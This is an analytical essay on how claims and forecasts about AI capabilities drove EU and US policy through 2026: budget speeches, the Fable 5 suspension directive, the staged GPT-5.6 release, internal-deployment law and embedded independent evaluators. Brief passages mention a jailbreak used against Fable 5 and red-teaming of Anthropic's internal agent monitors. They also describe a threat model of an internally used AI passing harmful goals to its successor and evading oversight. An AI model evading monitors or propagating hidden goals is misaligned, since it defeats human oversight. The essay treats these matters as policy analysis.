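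In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that the app used AI to complete purchases on almost any website. Prosecutors alleged that the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, and that workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

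Both cases concerned claims about what a company's technology already did, which investigators can check. Forecasts are much harder to punish. American law protects many predictions by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. An executive who sincerely predicts a breakthrough within two years usually runs very little legal risk, unlike one who falsely says that a product uses AI today.

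## How expectations of breakthroughs affect policy

Governments also have to act on AI forecasts, but they seldom disclose which ones. In Europe, critics pressed for the source of one forecast and learned that the president of the European Commission had relied on the heads of three technology companies.

### A forecast in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that officials negotiating the current budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. She concluded that the next budget would have to respond fast, because nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. She had been more cautious in *Remarks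 of President von der Leyen* (2023), her speech at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, where she said she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason.

MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) describes an open letter that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published on 10 November. According to the letter's text, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission had disclosed after a lengthy process that von der Leyen relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The scientists called these statements marketing and asked her to retract the claim and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200. They also found the same expectations in the Commission's AI Continent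 plan, which anticipates a leap in capabilities from the next generation of frontier models.

The scientists were right to question the evidence. All three executives sell AI or the chips it runs on, and the Commission disclosed no independent assessment. It is harder to say whether the forecast failed, because "approach human reasoning" is vague. By late 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, but the best public models still couldn't do the work of an Epoch AI employee. The letter also complained that the executives' statements lacked "formal proof", but no forecast can be formally proved.

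Von der Leyen used her forecast for 2026 to argue only for a budget that can adapt, which makes sense whether AI moves quickly or slowly. A bad forecast does more damage when a government uses it to justify a large purchase that pays off only if the forecast is right.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

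Jacob Helberg, a commission member who also advised the software company Palantir, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. That is a reason to want AGI if it can be built soon, but it isn't evidence that it can be. When the original Manhattan Project began, physicists had already split uranium atoms and could calculate roughly what a bomb would need. In 2024, nobody had a comparable design for AGI or an agreed test for recognising it.

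Announcing a race also gives the other side a reason to join it. If Chinese officials believe that Washington is about to fund AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, they have to plan for it even if they doubt the technology, much as chipmakers had to plan for Moore's law whether or not they believed in it. Still, the commission was not foolish to expect rapid progress, since AI advanced faster over the next two years than most forecasters had predicted.

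### What Mythos changed in Washington

American policy changed in 2026 because of a model that already existed. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its skill at hacking, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks and were protecting their systems. Some sceptics had called Anthropic's decision to restrict the model fearmongering or marketing, as The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell’s A.I. Anxiety* noted, but the two officials evidently took it more seriously.

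Ten days later the administration met Amodei, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend the preview to another 70 organisations. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, floated licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. On its first day in office, the same administration had scrapped a requirement for companies to submit safety tests.

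Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The leaked draft would have given the government access to models 90 days early. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

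The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

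The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who usually get it earlier than the public does, though news reports often describe the period as coming before public release. Mythos Preview went to its first partners on 7 April, so a full 30 days would have started on 8 March, less than two weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. A company that took part fully would therefore show the government a model while it was still new to most of the company's own employees.

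CSIS doubted that the order would change much. The main American developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release. But within ten days, the government had gone far beyond the order.

### The directive on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June it received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

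The government never published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The reported reason for the directive was that Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

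Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account against the government's evidence. But the government had more to justify, since it was withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. The legal basis was also awkward because, as the Harvard Law Review pointed out, the administration had itself rescinded the rule in May 2025 that would have added the trained parameters of AI models to the list of controlled exports. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold.

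The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic had worked with officials on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. The company also agreed to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although the order of 2 June did not require any company to get approval.

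### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit it to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

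OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It rated the most capable version, Sol, below its "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

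CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official told the site, "No such permission is required or granted".

The official was legally right, but a company that had just watched a rival lose its best product with 90 minutes' notice had strong reasons to treat a request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime. Other critics worried that officials could favour some companies over others because there were no published criteria and no way to appeal.

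The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers couldn't see which models it covered or who got early access. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop companies from sharing models with other governments.

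*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. If that lag holds, the exemption could weaken the framework, because an ability that officials check in a closed model could appear about half a year later in an exempt one that anyone can download.

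### Abilities that officials had seen and abilities they feared

These decisions rested on very different evidence.

| Decision | Ability at issue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project proposal, November 2024 | AGI | No such system existed |
| Von der Leyen's speech, May 2025 | Reasoning close to a person's | Statements by three company heads |
| Meeting with banks, April 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic's results, largely supported by British government tests |
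| Directive on Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking skill that a jailbreak might unlock | An unpublished report; minor, known flaws according to Anthropic |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Hacking skill like that of Mythos | OpenAI's tests and the government's early look at the model |

Von der Leyen and the congressional commission were responding to AI that nobody had built, whereas Bessent and Powell were responding to a model that could already find serious flaws. Fable 5 falls in between, because its underlying ability was real but how much of that ability the jailbreak exposed is doubtful.

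Even when a model has demonstrated an ability, the harm may still be a forecast. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a network with no active defenders, which does not show that criminals with such a model could bring down a bank. That summer, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the timeline for AI's cyber risks "is not years, it is months". They had good evidence that the tools were improving, but it was much less certain how soon attackers would do serious damage with them.

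### The law on unreleased models

The US government's interventions in 2026 mostly concerned who could use a model outside the company that developed it. A few laws also cover what a company does with a model internally.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, have nearly identical rules on disclosing unreleased models. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. But large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

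Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". Use of a model can grow from a few researchers trying it out to thousands of employees relying on it, with no clear day on which the duty begins. Regulators also get the confidential summaries only once a quarter. Anthropic used Mythos for 42 days before announcing it, so a company could start using a similar model just after one summary and announce it before the next.

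A model in internal use can also change a lot between summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. The summaries don't include the underlying test data, and neither state can independently verify the summaries.

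New York's law will require large developers to register and renew every two years, so regulators will at least know which companies to ask. California's law has no register, but unlike New York's, it protects certain employees who report dangers. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. In both states the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

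How far the EU's AI Act applies to companies' internal use of AI is still an open question, according to Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (May 2026). The act covers companies that put an AI system into service for their "own use", which seems to include a laboratory running its own model. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to develop a commercial product would not qualify for the exemption, though no one has tested this. Under the EU's code of practice, regulators receive a detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market. Until then, they mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

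All these laws depend heavily on what companies choose to tell regulators. Regulators' powers to demand more information are of little use if they don't know that a model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

### Whether delaying release makes people safer

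Rules that apply only at release could make hidden models a bigger problem. *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project post that criticised the handling of Mythos, argues that delaying a release widens the gap between what a company has and what the public can see, unless the company also slows its own development and internal use.

One argument concerns AI that can do AI research. A company first uses such a model internally to build a stronger successor. If the first model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people inside the company, it can pass this on to the successor. Testing the successor for safety just before release is then too late, because the important decisions were made while the first model was working in private. Delaying a model's release also leaves the public with less understanding of what AI can do, concentrates the power of AI in fewer hands, and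 leaves outside researchers with weaker models to study.

The main objection to prompt public release is misuse. Criminals and terrorists can use a public model as well as researchers, and a delay gives defenders time to repair software or prepare for biological attacks. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that holding back the first really dangerous models would probably reduce misuse in the short term. The effect over several years is less clear, because people learn about risks by using models, and many more defenders can use a public one. The post also considers keeping public models permanently well behind the best private ones to give defenders an advantage. It warns that this would be expensive and hard to sustain, and that society would be badly prepared if public models ever caught up suddenly.

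According to the post, another drawback of early release, which may be the largest, is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research, so everyone reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. The post still concludes that the benefits of release are probably greater, but says this is far from certain.

The lengths of the actual delays matter here. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 added about half a point to the gap between private and public models:

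13 / 365 × 14 ≈ 0.5

Anthropic's 105-day wait with Mythos added about four. Waiting a couple of weeks to test a model or fix known flaws adds little by this measure, and the misuse argument is strongest over periods that short. The argument against delay becomes much stronger when a wait lasts months and the company is using the model to build the next one. The directive on Fable 5 was unusual in covering Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have slowed the company's own work too.

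### Outsiders inside the companies

If a model has to stay private for a while, letting independent people examine it reduces some of the drawbacks. For example, Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

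OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November, are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

The comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of the companies sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even a few redactions can also matter. After Anthropic cut parts of METR's study of the company's research speed, readers couldn't check much of the reasoning.

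Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could regularly publish some facts at little risk, such as how long internal models work without a person steering them. They also propose publishing benchmark scores for internal models after each major update, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Figures like these would let outsiders track the progress of private models, which they now have to guess from public ones.

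### Two ways to be wrong

Governments have both acted on hype that came to nothing and dismissed real advances as hype. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped push the United States into the first mistake in the 1980s. Britain had already made the second when it accepted James Lighthill's pessimism about tasks such as handwriting recognition.

Which mistake is worse depends on what the government would do. A precaution is worth taking if

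p × L > C

where p is the chance that the claim is true, L is the harm the precaution would prevent if it is, and C is what the precaution costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a true claim means $20 billion of preventable harm. A precaution that costs $1 billion is worth taking if the claim has more than a 5% chance of being true, but one that costs $15 billion needs more than 75%. Officials who think a rumour is probably false can therefore still be right to act on it, if they do something cheap.

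Telling banks to check their defences took little effort and would have been useful even if Anthropic had exaggerated, because banks face plenty of other attackers. If officials had accepted the sceptics' view that Mythos was a marketing exercise, banks would have lost time they needed. Switching off Fable 5 was far more disruptive, so it needed better evidence than a jailbreak that, on Anthropic's account, revealed nothing new. A national project to build AGI would need even stronger evidence, since it would be expensive, hard to stop and likely to provoke a rival.

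The calculation ignores that the public notices one of the two mistakes more than the other. If banks repair their software and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the warning was hype or the repairs worked. A successful precaution can therefore look foolish, while an official who ignores a warning often faces no consequences for years. A record of what officials believed, and on what evidence, would help people judge them later. But the European Commission disclosed its sources only after a long struggle, and the American threshold for a dangerous model is classified.
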